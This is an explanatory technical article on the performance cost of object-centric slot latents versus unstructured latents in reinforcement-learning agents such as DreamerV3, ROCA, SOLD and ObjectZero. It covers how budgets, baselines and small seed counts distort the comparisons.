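# The performance cost of object-centric latents in reinforcement learning

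## How unstructured and object-centric agents represent a scene

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Many strong agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts future states and rewards from past observations and actions. The world model usually compresses each camera image into a smaller set of numbers, called the latent, and makes its predictions in terms of those numbers.

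World models differ in how they lay out that latent. Most use an unstructured latent, which is not divided by object and may be a single vector or code, or a fixed grid of features for patches of the image. Others use an object-centric latent, a collection of vectors that should each describe one object. An object-centric latent is easier for a person to read, because one can look up what the agent has stored about a particular object. Whether agents with object-centric latents earn less reward or need more training data or computing time is an empirical question.

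### One table, four cubes

In a simple example, an agent controls a simulated robot arm above a table with four cubes, one red and three in other colours. It earns reward by moving the red cube to a marked spot, and the other three are distractors. Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) built a set of similar robot tasks in *SOLD*, some with a red target and up to four distractors.

DreamerV3, the most common unstructured agent in these comparisons, stores the whole picture as one state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that at the default size of 200 million parameters, this state holds 8,192 numbers of running memory plus a set of discrete codes with 64 possible values each. Control experiments tend to use a smaller version with 12 million parameters. A decoder can turn the state back into an image, so the state must encode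 the red cube, but no particular entry stands for it, and nobody can identify which part of the state would change if the cube moved.

An object-centric agent stores a scene as a short list of vectors called slots. Mosbach and colleagues gave each slot 128 numbers. Ideally, their scene takes six slots, or 768 numbers, with one slot for the arm, one for each cube and one for the background. In practice, slots don't always match objects one to one. In one of their frames, the robot is split across three slots, with separate slots for parts such as the gripper jaws. In another, one slot holds the whole arm and a surplus slot stays empty. Shadows are usually in the same slot as the object that casts them. Still, a decoder can draw each slot separately, so a person can see what it represents.

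A grid of patch features falls between the two. It has many vectors, but it counts as unstructured here because it divides the image by location rather than by object. When the red cube slides across the table, its description passes from one vector to the next, and a cube on a boundary is described by two vectors at once.

### Return, steps, policy and value

An agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

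$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\tau}r_{t+\tau}$$

DreamerV3 uses a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away is weighted at about 37 percent of its full amount. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy.

An environment step is one tick of the game or simulator, and researchers measure training data in these steps. Agents often repeat each action for several steps, so they make fewer decisions than there are steps. The Atari100k benchmark, a set of 26 video games, allows 400,000 environment steps. With every action repeated four times, the agent makes 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play. Sample efficiency means how few environment steps an agent needs to reach a given score, so a comparison has to specify whether it counts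 environment steps or decisions.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, draw the usual line between two families of method. Model-free methods estimate the policy or the value directly from interaction with the environment; PPO, a common baseline, is one of them. Model-based methods first learn a model of the environment and then plan with it. In the notation of Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, the model is a distribution

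$$p_\theta(s_{t+1},\,o_{t+1},\,r_t \mid s_t,\,a_t)$$

over the next latent state, the next observation and the reward, given the current latent state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. Slots can serve as the latent in either family. A model-free policy can take slots as input without anything predicting how they will move.

### DreamerV3 step by step

DreamerV3 uses the same configuration for more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Minecraft, which is a major reason researchers compare other world models with it.

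The first component is an image encoder. A convolutional network shrinks the camera image to a 4×4 or 6×6 grid of features and flattens the grid into one vector. The encoder uses this vector and the running memory $h_t$ to compute several categorical distributions, then samples one value from each to form the code $z_t$. The previous version, DreamerV2, replaced the Gaussian variables of the first Dreamer with categorical ones (*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, 2020).

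The second component is a recurrent network that updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},\,z_{t-1},\,a_{t-1})$$

The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the model's state. Another network, the dynamics predictor, predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, without the image. The later steps depend on this prediction, because if it is accurate, the model can use it in place of a real observation and continue for many steps without new images.

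Three losses train the world model together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ penalizes errors in reconstructing the image and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the guess to match the code that the encoder produced. The representation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ trains the encoder to produce codes that are easy to guess. Unchecked, the representation loss could remove the information from the codes, so it gets a small weight, and both it and the dynamics loss switch off once the mismatch between the guess and the code falls below a fixed threshold.

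Hafner and colleagues also blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent on 14 tasks, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. So DreamerV3 mainly keeps the information about the table that it needs to reconstruct the image, and no term in the loss rewards it for representing the cubes separately.

The last two networks, the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value estimate), learn from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state in the agent's stored experience. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps. At each step, the critic's training target is the predicted reward plus a discounted blend of 5 percent the critic's own estimate and 95 percent the same target computed one step later. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate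 alone is used to account for rewards beyond it. The actor is trained to raise the probability of actions whose return beat the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for staying random enough to explore. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor without lookahead.

Later systems replace parts of this design. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes STORM as a version with a transformer in place of the recurrent network. One object-centric agent for games builds on STORM.

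### Search and sampled plans

Other agents use their model when choosing actions. MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.) has one network that encodes observations into a hidden state, another that predicts the next hidden state and reward after an action, and a third that predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state. Before each move, it runs a tree search. Each simulation follows the tree to an untried action and adds a node there with the model's predicted reward, state, policy and value. MuZero used 50 simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in board games. It picks actions in proportion to how often the search visited them, and trains its policy network to imitate the search. EfficientZero and its successor, EfficientZeroV2, build on MuZero.

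MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, policies and values, and never reconstructs an image. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that its hidden state has no environment semantics attached to it. This makes the state harder for a person to interpret than DreamerV3's, which can at least be decoded into a picture. Unstructured agents therefore differ in how opaque they are.

The third way of using a model has no need for a policy network at all. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, planned with the cross-entropy method:

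1. Sample many random sequences of future actions from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Let the model predict the outcome of each sequence, and score it.
3. Keep the best few, refit the Gaussian to them, and sample again.
4. After several rounds, carry out the first action of the average plan, observe the result, and start over.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026), the planner evaluates 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best 30. It runs for 30 rounds, so one plan of 25 environment steps takes 9,000 imagined futures. The agent gets the goal as a target state, and the planner minimizes the distance between the predicted latent and the goal's latent, so the layout of the latent directly affects planning.

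### How Slot Attention finds objects

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn et al., 2020) introduced the module that most slot encoders now share. It takes $N$ feature vectors, one for each location in the image, and returns $K$ slots. The slots start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns. The module then refines them over a few rounds, three in the original experiments.

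In each round the module computes a match score $M_{ij}$ between location $i$ and slot $j$, as a dot product of learned projections divided by $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is their dimension. It then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\text{attn}_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{il}}}$$

The denominator sums over the slots, so the weights at each location add up to one, and one slot's weight there can rise only if other slots' weights fall. Suppose a patch on the red cube matches three slots with scores 3, 1 and 0. The weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the patch is assigned mostly to the best match. Ordinary attention normalizes over the inputs instead, so two slots could both represent the red cube while none represents the blue one.

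A recurrent unit then updates each slot using the weighted mean of the features assigned to it. A slot that began slightly closer to the red cube now holds more of it, so it gets more red patches in the next round. Locatello and colleagues compare this to soft k-means clustering, with slots as the cluster centres.

Training needs no object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a full-size RGB image and a mask. A softmax across slots makes the masks sum to one at every pixel, and the model is trained so that the mask-weighted sum of the images matches the original. Because each slot has limited capacity, it should be able to encode one coherent object more easily than scattered pieces of several. This usually works on simple scenes, but the loss measures only how well the image is reconstructed, so three slots can end up representing parts of the same robot.

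In video, each slot also has to stay on the same object across frames. SAVi, a video version of Slot Attention, starts each frame with the slots from the previous frame. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists further variants, including SLATE, which decodes with a transformer, and DINOSAUR, which reconstructs features from DINO, a pretrained vision network, instead of pixels. VideoSAUR and SlotContrast extend the use of DINO features to video. OC-STORM, an agent for Atari and other games, is outside this family and takes its object features from a segmentation network.

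### Predicting slots, and putting them back together

The world model has to predict how the slots change. Older systems used a graph network, in which each object is a node. A shared network computes a message for every pair of objects, and a second shared network updates each object from its own state and the messages it received. Newer systems mostly use a transformer, in which every slot attends to the others and to the past. The transformer in SOLD, the agent of Mosbach and colleagues, uses one kind of attention to link a slot to its own history and another to link all slots at the same moment. Both the graph networks and the transformers apply the same weights to every slot. The agent's action is an additional input, and the model has to learn that the action moves the arm and that cubes move when the arm hits them.

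The policy, value and reward networks face a different difficulty, which is that slots form a set and their order carries no meaning. Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the output slots in the same way and changes nothing else. The red cube may be in slot 2 in one episode and slot 5 in the next. Six slots can be ordered in 720 ways, and a plain network that takes them joined end to end would have to learn that all 720 describe the same table.

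An aggregator is a layer that combines all slots into one vector, regardless of their order. The simplest aggregator processes each slot with the same small network and adds up the results. A transformer can do more because it lets slots exchange information before it merges them, and a task such as "reach the cube whose colour differs from the rest" requires comparing slots. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu et al., 2023) used a transformer for both slots and image patches. Only the patches needed an extra code for their position. An agent with a single-vector latent has no aggregator to train, so this layer is one place where an object-centric agent can lose performance for reasons that have little to do with objects.

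Slot order also matters when a planner measures the distance between a predicted state and a goal. If slot 2 holds the red cube in the prediction and the blue cube in the goal, the distance between them doesn't show how close either cube is to its goal. Nazirjonov and colleagues avoid this with SlotContrast, which trains each slot to keep representing the same object over time. With VideoSAUR, the planner has to find the best pairing of slots at every planning step.

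Most of these ideas are older than Slot Attention. COBRA (2019) learned object representations without labels. Yoon and colleagues note that it paired them with a simple search, whereas later agents use a learned policy. OP3 (2019) and C-SWM (2020) combined object encoders with relational dynamics, mostly on synthetic physics scenes. SlotFormer later used a transformer instead of a graph network, which let slot dynamics scale to richer videos.

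### Scoring the slots

Researchers usually judge slots by how well their masks line up with the true objects. Two scores dominate.

FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, measures grouping. It ignores background pixels and looks at every pair of the remaining ones. Let $P$ be the number of pairs, $A$ the number that share an object, $B$ the number that share a slot and $S$ the number that share both. Chance alone would produce about $E=AB/P$ shared pairs, and the score corrects for that:

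$$\text{FG-ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)-E}$$

A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The other score, mean best overlap (mBO), is the overlap between each object and the slot mask that best matches it, averaged over all objects. Overlap is the area the object and mask share divided by their combined area.

Suppose an image contains a red cube and a blue cube, each made of four pixels. Then $P=28$ and $A=12$, and the scores for four possible outcomes are as follows.

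| What the slots cover | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| One slot exactly on each cube | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One slot on each cube, each spilling over four background pixels | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The red slot also takes one blue pixel | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| One slot covers both cubes | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The spilling slots and the merged slot get the same mean best overlap (mBO), even though only the spilling slots keep the cubes apart. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) distinguishes these cases, but it ignores background pixels, so masks twice the size of their objects can still get a perfect score. It is therefore useful to report both metrics. For video, the scores are computed over a whole clip, so a slot that switches cubes halfway through lowers the score even if each frame is segmented well.

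On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with simple solid objects, Slot Attention reached an FG-ARI of 98.8 percent. When Locatello and colleagues replaced the attention module with a plain feedforward network, the score fell to 60.4 percent, so competition between slots does seem to help separate the objects. Neither score measures reward, however, and an agent might need much less than a perfect mask, or information that a mask does not contain.

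### The two promises

Locatello and colleagues open their paper with the two benefits that the field expects from object-centric latents: better sample efficiency and better generalization.

Object-centric latents may improve sample efficiency because, as Mosbach and colleagues argue, objects and their interactions give a compact description of an environment's dynamics. Cubes obey the same rules whatever their colour, so a model that applies the same weights to every slot gets four examples of cube motion from each frame of the table scene. What it learns from the blue cube applies immediately to the red one. A model with one undivided state may have to learn separately how each part of the scene behaves. The policy should benefit too, because it can ignore the distractors' slots once it has learned that they do not matter, whereas an agent with a single vector must first learn to disentangle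 them. An unstructured latent may still learn the same regularities, but it is expected to need more environment steps.

Object-centric agents should generalize because their slots share a format, so any slot can hold any object. A new arrangement of familiar objects is then a new combination of familiar vectors, and a fifth cube takes one more slot. Nazirjonov and colleagues argue in causal terms that if the latent is divided into the same parts as the world, a change to one object should leave the description of the others intact.

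This argument applies only to new combinations of known objects. Dividing a scene into slots does not help the encoder produce a sensible vector for a shape or colour it has never encountered. Yoon and colleagues raise a related doubt, that slots separate objects from one another but may not separate an object's colour from its shape.

Extending a model to more objects also depends on how its slots are initialized. Locatello and colleagues draw all starting slots from one shared distribution, which lets them add slots after training. They point out that methods that learn a separate starting vector for each slot cannot do this. Mosbach and colleagues still chose separately learned starting slots because training was more stable, and Nazirjonov and colleagues also used them. Both groups' control agents therefore lack one of the properties that support extension to more objects.

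For several years researchers mostly took both benefits for granted. Yoon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had tested them systematically for reinforcement learning, since most evaluations measured only segmentation quality or the prediction of object properties. In 2026 Nazirjonov and colleagues wrote that object-centric world models had still not been tested on planning under changed conditions, and ran their own study for that reason.

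## How to measure what object structure costs

Testing these promises takes a number. Let $S_U(b)$ be the score that an unstructured agent reaches with a budget $b$, and $S_O(b)$ the score that an object-centric agent reaches with the same budget. The cost of object structure is the difference:

$$C(b)=S_U(b)-S_O(b)$$

If the unstructured agent moves the red cube to its spot in 85 percent of episodes and the object-centric agent does so in 80 percent, the cost is 5 percentage points. A negative cost means the structure helped. An interpretability tax is a positive cost that someone accepts to get the more readable latent.

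The score here is reward or success rate, not the accuracy of the world model. For example, the object-centric world model in *Dyn-O* predicts rollouts of the Procgen video games more accurately than DreamerV3 does. But better predictions do not necessarily make an agent play better, so we cannot calculate $C$ from that result.

The length of training can also determine whether object structure appears to help or hurt performance. *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* (Ugadiarov, Vorobyov and Panov, 2023) compared its object-centric agent, ROCA, with DreamerV3 on a 5×5 grid world, where the agent moves four shapes, one cell at a time, onto a fixed cross. DreamerV3 learned slightly faster and more steadily, but ROCA eventually reached a higher return, so stopping the runs early would have shown a small disadvantage for ROCA instead of a gain.

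### What counts as an equal budget

Most papers compare agents at equal numbers of environment steps, but count only the steps taken while the policy is learning, which leaves out the data used to train the slot encoder. Ugadiarov and colleagues trained SLATE on 300,000 frames for their grid worlds and a million for a robot task, all collected by an agent acting at random, and then froze it. Mosbach and colleagues also used about a million frames, but they mark the resulting offset on SOLD's learning curves, which makes the comparison much fairer.

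Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose an unstructured agent needs 400,000 steps to learn a task, while an object-centric agent needs 300,000 steps plus a million pretraining frames. Counting only the steps of policy learning, structure saves a quarter of the data. Counting everything, it more than triples the bill. If $n$ tasks share one encoder, the object-centric agent needs

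$$300{,}000+\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{n}$$

frames per task, and it breaks even at ten tasks.

Ugadiarov and colleagues shared one encoder between two grid-world tasks, and Mosbach and colleagues reused theirs for two extra reaching tasks. But when Ugadiarov and colleagues randomly gave some shapes new colours, ROCA with the old frozen encoder failed to learn the task within 400,000 steps, though it did learn when the encoder kept training alongside the policy.

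One could instead pretrain the unstructured agent too, but it is not obvious how much. Ugadiarov and colleagues took the image encoder from a DreamerV3 agent that had already solved the task and put it into a new one. This did not speed up learning, whether or not they froze the encoder. Starting from a pretrained world model sped it up a lot, but they excluded that version as unfair to ROCA. Their objection is reasonable, since a full world model includes dynamics and rewards, which SLATE never learns. Still, a slot encoder supplies much more than a few convolutional layers do. A closer match would be a DreamerV3 world model pretrained on the same random frames without rewards.

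Comparing agents by environment steps alone misses differences in compute, and an agent can need fewer steps if it trains more on each one. DreamerV3's train ratio controls how much it trains on stored experience for each new step it collects. Ugadiarov and colleagues raised it from 32 to 512 because more frequent training improved sample efficiency, so their DreamerV3 did sixteen times as much training per step as it would have at the lower setting. Object structure also adds compute in ROCA, whose graph networks process every ordered pair of slots, which means 30 pairs for six slots and 90 for ten.

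Human labeling may be the easiest requirement to overlook. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* excludes OC-STORM and a robot agent called FOCUS from its comparisons because both rely on annotated object masks. Such an agent could learn in fewer steps than one without object structure and still require more human work, because someone has to draw the masks.

### What each comparison can prove

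A whole-system comparison runs two complete agents on the same tasks. It is the right test for choosing which agent to use, but it gives little evidence about why one of them won, since the agents usually differ in their losses, network sizes, planning and tuning as well as in their latents. In one such comparison, *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025), policies trained on object latents did worse than DreamerV3, but the score alone cannot establish whether the object latents caused the gap.

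A swap keeps one backbone and changes the representation. This comes closest to measuring $C$, but it is hard to change only the representation. Slots need an aggregator and usually a different dynamics network, and most come from a pretrained encoder. Leaving those parts out can also bias the comparison, because a backbone designed for a single vector may handle a set of slots badly.

In a slot-quality sweep, researchers keep the object-centric agent fixed and vary how cleanly its slots cover the objects. This shows whether better slots would raise the score. To measure how much object structure lowers the score, researchers also need an unstructured agent in the same experiment.

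### ObjectZero and the choice of baseline

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* introduces ObjectZero, an agent that allows one of the cleaner comparisons for measuring the effect of object structure. Its developers started from the code of EfficientZeroV2, which plans by tree search. They kept the search and most of the settings, but changed the following parts.

| Part | EfficientZeroV2 | ObjectZero |
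|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Convolutional, trained with the rest | SLATE or DINOSAUR, pretrained and frozen |
| Dynamics model | Convolutional | Graph network |
| Reward, value and policy | Convolutional and feedforward layers | Graph network, sum over slots, feedforward layers |
| Loss on the predicted latent | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
| Gradient clipping | Default | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | Default | 0.02 on Block Lifting, otherwise the same |

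The tests used two simulated robot tasks. In Object Reaching, from the CausalWorld simulator, a robot finger has to touch one particular object, and touching a distractor first ends the episode without reward. In Block Lifting, from Robosuite, an arm has to raise a cube above a set height.

On Object Reaching, ObjectZero learned faster than DreamerV3 and about as fast as EfficientZeroV2. On Block Lifting, it slightly beat DreamerV3 and nearly matched EfficientZeroV2. A paper with DreamerV3 as its only unstructured baseline could therefore have reported that slots help on both tasks, but compared with EfficientZeroV2, slots required almost no extra environment steps.

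EfficientZeroV2 is a better baseline than DreamerV3 for judging the slots, because it shares ObjectZero's search and its method of estimating values. On Object Reaching, EfficientZeroV2 learned about as fast as ObjectZero, and both learned faster than DreamerV3. This suggests that most of ObjectZero's lead over DreamerV3 there came from the backbone it shares with EfficientZeroV2. DreamerV3 might also have come closer with more training, since its train ratio was 128, a quarter of what Ugadiarov and colleagues used on Object Reaching.

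The near tie reflects the combined effect of everything in the table. Slots might have helped while the frozen encoder hurt performance, or any benefit might have come from the graph networks. The tasks are also a weak test of whether object structure helps, since neither requires the agent to compare objects. The target in Object Reaching never changes, and Block Lifting has only one cube.

ObjectZero and EfficientZeroV2 learned at about the same speed, but ObjectZero needed more data when pretraining is included. SLATE needed a million frames for Object Reaching, and DINOSAUR needed 300,000 for Block Lifting, on top of DINO's own pretraining. EfficientZeroV2 needed none of this pretraining.

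### ROCA: a cost on one backbone and a gain on another

ROCA's developers tried slots in two different backbones and got opposite answers.

Ugadiarov and colleagues first put slots into DreamerV3 in the simplest way, by concatenating them and using the result as the agent's input. For the robot task, this input was ten slots of 192 numbers each, or 1,920 in total. Ordinary DreamerV3 beat this version on every task in the comparison. They concluded that DreamerV3 cannot use object-centric representations efficiently.

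That seems right for slots joined end to end, but the result is narrow. SLATE can shuffle its slots from one step to the next, so the experiment measured the cost of slots without a suitable aggregator. Ugadiarov and colleagues later published another agent, Object-Centric Dreamer (2025). *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* cites it but does not use it as a baseline, so the results do not show how ObjectZero compares with it.

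ROCA itself builds on soft actor-critic, or SAC, a model-free method whose critic estimates the return of each action and whose actor earns a bonus for staying random. ROCA's critic also contains a world model, which it uses to look one step ahead:

$$Q(z,a)=r(z,a)+\gamma\,V(z')$$

Here $z$ is the current set of slots, $z'$ is the set the world model predicts after action $a$, $r$ is the predicted reward and $V$ is the estimated value of the predicted slots. Graph networks compute all of these and the policy.

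To find out which parts mattered, Ugadiarov and colleagues compared five agents, each with its own hyperparameter search:

1. SAC with an ordinary convolutional encoder.
2. SAC with slots, averaged into one vector.
3. The averaged slots again, with an undivided world model in the critic.
4. Separate slots, with graph networks for the actor and critic.
5. ROCA, which adds the object-centric world model.

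Averaged slots clearly outperformed the convolutional encoder only in the simple 5×5 navigation task, and the undivided world model did not speed up learning. Separate slots outperformed every single-vector version, and ROCA did better still. Slots therefore improve performance with SAC if the networks after the encoder treat them as separate objects. Pretraining alone does not explain the gain, because the averaged version had the same pretrained encoder.

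None of the five agents applied a graph network to an unstructured latent, such as a grid of image patches. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of separate slots and graph networks. Part of the gain might have come from comparing parts of a scene, whether or not those parts are objects.

Whole-system comparisons of ROCA with DreamerV3 also vary by task. On a larger grid with seven shapes to move, ROCA brought five of them to the target, while no baseline earned a positive return. ROCA and DreamerV3 performed about equally on a pushing task in the small grid. On PushCube, a more realistic robot task, ROCA learned more slowly than DreamerV3.

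Ugadiarov and colleagues attribute the PushCube result to poor slot quality. DINOSAUR, the encoder they used there, reached an FG-ARI of about 65 percent, compared with over 90 percent for SLATE in the grid worlds. This explanation is plausible, but the simulator, task and encoder also changed, so confirming it would require an experiment that varies only slot quality.

The ROCA paper includes one useful check on other tasks, replacing the slots with the true state of each object. In the grid worlds, the agent given true states did better than ROCA, so imperfect slots probably lowered ROCA's performance there. On Object Reaching, however, ROCA learned faster from slots than the other agent did from true states, so slot errors are very unlikely to have been what limited ROCA on that task.

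### When the ablation is a weak baseline

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much that part contributed. Mosbach and colleagues removed SOLD's slots by replacing its slot encoder and decoder with a convolutional autoencoder, which compresses each image into a single vector of 512 numbers. SOLD beat this version by a wide margin, which they took as evidence that object-centric representations are effective for these tasks.

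However, the results also include stronger unstructured agents, including DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which plans in a latent space without reconstructing images. The table gives average success rates on the four easier tasks, where the agent doesn't have to find the odd one out. The performance cost is each agent's score minus SOLD's.

| Agent | Parameters | Average success | Cost of slots against this agent |
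|---|---|---|---|
| SOLD without slots | about 60 million | 55.1% | −34.3 points |
| DreamerV3 | 12 million | 81.7% | −7.7 points |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 84.2% | −5.2 points |
| SOLD | 12 million | 89.4% | |

The 34-point gain shrinks by more than three quarters when the baseline is DreamerV3 instead of the ablated agent. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also lack slots but score over 25 points higher than the ablated agent, so missing slots alone do not explain its low score.

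The ablated agent was not too small either. Mosbach and colleagues doubled the width of its transformers to make up for having one latent vector instead of several, which left it five times as large as SOLD or DreamerV3. But the rest of SOLD was designed around slots, and its attention between slots has nothing to link when there is only one vector. DreamerV3's parts, by contrast, were developed to work with an undivided latent.

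The ablation still shows that SOLD depends on its slots, which is useful to anyone building on SOLD. But it greatly overestimates $C$, because nobody who wanted an unstructured agent would choose the ablated one.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of the cost. Taking the better of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on each easier task gives an unstructured average of 92.6 percent and a cost of +3.2 points. This comparison favors the unstructured side because it picks the winner after seeing the results, but it shows that we can conclude little about the easier tasks from the averages.

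### Three seeds

Reinforcement learning results vary between runs of the same method because each run starts from its own random seed, which sets things like the initial network weights and the random choices made during exploration. One run may find a reward much earlier than another. Published comparisons in this field use two to five seeds per agent, and the experiments on ROCA, ObjectZero and SOLD all used three.

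SOLD's hardest picking task, where the arm must lift the block whose colour differs from the rest, shows the problem. Mosbach and colleagues report a success rate of 56.4 percent for SOLD, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and 33.9 percent for DreamerV3, with a standard deviation of 36. SOLD leads by 22.5 points. With three seeds each, the standard error of that lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{3}+\frac{36^2}{3}}\approx 25 \text{ points}$$

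which is larger than the lead itself. A 95 percent confidence interval that allows for the small sample runs from roughly −50 to +95 points. Success rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so this result on its own rules out very little.

Three seeds are enough to compare two methods when the gap between them is large and results vary little between seeds. On the task of reaching for the odd one out, SOLD succeeded 91.8 percent of the time and DreamerV3 14.6 percent, with standard deviations of 1 and 6 points. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so even a conservative confidence interval puts SOLD more than 50 points ahead.

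Most claims about an interpretability tax concern much smaller gaps. Suppose each agent's success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. For a 95 percent interval to exclude zero, the observed gap must exceed about 22 points with two seeds per agent, 11 with three and 7 with five. Experiments with so few seeds would usually fail to detect a real drop of 5 points.

The deviation printed beside an average can measure the spread between tasks rather than between seeds. SOLD reports an average of 81.7 ± 21 for DreamerV3 on the easier tasks. The 21 matches the spread between DreamerV3's four task scores, so it reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Reading it as variation between seeds would make the average seem far less certain than it is.

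Evaluation also adds noise. The learning curves for ROCA and ObjectZero average over 30 episodes and three seeds. An agent whose true success rate is 80 percent will often score between 65 and 95 percent in a batch of 30 episodes. More test episodes would reduce this noise, but they would not make up for having only three training runs.

ObjectZero's near tie with EfficientZeroV2 is therefore an imprecise result. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* reports it as learning curves with shaded standard deviations. Overlapping curves from three runs are compatible with ObjectZero performing modestly worse, modestly better or the same.

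## Control tasks: when objects must be compared and when one object is enough

ObjectZero nearly tied with its unstructured counterpart on two tasks where the agent never has to compare objects. The gaps are much larger on tasks that require comparison, and some are large enough to detect with three seeds.

Yoon and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence in 2023, when they trained agents on five small tasks with eleven encoders. The agents are simple by current standards, and none has a world model. But the study covers more kinds of latent under one learning algorithm than later comparisons do, and its main result has held up fairly well.

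### Five tasks and eleven encoders

Four of the tasks take place in flat scenes of 64 by 64 pixels. The agent is a red ball that starts in the centre and moves up, down, left or right.

- **Object Goal:** touch the blue square. Touching anything else ends the episode without reward.
- **Object Interaction:** push the blue square into a marked corner. The ball can't push two objects at once, so it has to steer around the others.
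- **Object Comparison:** touch the only object that has no duplicate in the scene.
- **Property Comparison:** touch the object whose colour, or whose shape, appears nowhere else in the scene.

The fifth task is Object Reaching, which uses the same robot finger as ROCA and ObjectZero. Only the two comparison tasks are relational, meaning that an agent must compare objects with each other to identify the target.

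Yoon and colleagues trained every agent with PPO for 2 million steps and averaged the results over three seeds. The slots serve only as input to the policy and value networks, so the experiment tests whether slots are a good format for making decisions, not whether they are easy to predict.

The unstructured encoders included a plain convolutional network (CNN), which learned together with the policy, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), pretrained to compress the whole image into 256 numbers. Two others produced a grid of region features, one taken from the CNN's own feature map and the other from a masked autoencoder (MAE), which was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of an image. The slot encoders were SLATE, two sizes of Slot Attention, and IODINE, an older method that refines its object vectors over several rounds. For the flat tasks, the pretrained encoders all learned from the same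 million random scenes. Another agent received the true colour, shape, size and position of every object, to give a rough upper limit on performance.

The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is the best unstructured score minus SLATE's, so a negative number means slots helped.

| Task | True state | CNN | VAE | CNN regions | MAE regions | SLATE | Cost of slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
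| Object Goal | 97.4 | 98.7 | 67.4 | 97.6 | 90.1 | 98.5 | +0.2 |
| Object Interaction | 79.5 | 78.4 | 34.0 | 29.1 | 4.9 | 78.7 | −0.3 |
| Object Comparison | 97.3 | 22.5 | 38.6 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 97.9 | −59.3 |
| Property Comparison | 96.8 | 23.2 | 38.7 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 98.0 | −59.3 |

On Object Goal, nine of the eleven encoders succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, so slots added almost nothing. On the comparison tasks, SLATE matched the agent given the true state, and both sizes of Slot Attention came close, with success rates of 95 percent or more. The comparison scenes contain four objects, so an agent that heads for one at random succeeds 25 percent of the time. The CNN and both region encoders were still slightly below that rate after 2 million steps.

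The results on Object Interaction are less favorable to slots. The true-state agent reached only about 80 percent success because distractors sometimes block every path to the corner. SLATE and the CNN both matched it, but the CNN needed fewer environment steps and no pretraining images. Slot Attention and IODINE failed almost completely.

Object Reaching is an exception to the pattern. Its target is always the blue cube, yet the agent with SLATE learned faster and reached better final performance than agents with a CNN, a VAE or even the true state. This happened even though SLATE sometimes split objects between slots and captured the finger poorly. ObjectZero later only matched EfficientZeroV2 on this kind of task, so part of SLATE's advantage probably came from weak baselines.

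### Why an odd one out is hard

Suppose a scene contains five objects:

| Object | Appearance | Identical objects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A | blue square | 1 |
| B | blue square | 1 |
| C | green triangle | 1 |
| D | green triangle | 1 |
| E | blue triangle | 0 |

The target is E. If we paint D blue, D and E become duplicates and the target becomes C, although C looks the same as before. No detector for a particular appearance can therefore solve this task. In Object Goal, by contrast, a filter that responds to blue squares is enough, and convolutional networks learn such filters easily.

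The direct solution is to count each object's duplicates. If $x_i$ is the appearance of object $i$, its count is

$$m_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[x_i=x_j]$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The target is the object with $m_i=0$. Each of the five objects has four others to check, which makes $5\times4/2=10$ different pairs. A transformer aggregator can make these comparisons before it merges the slots.

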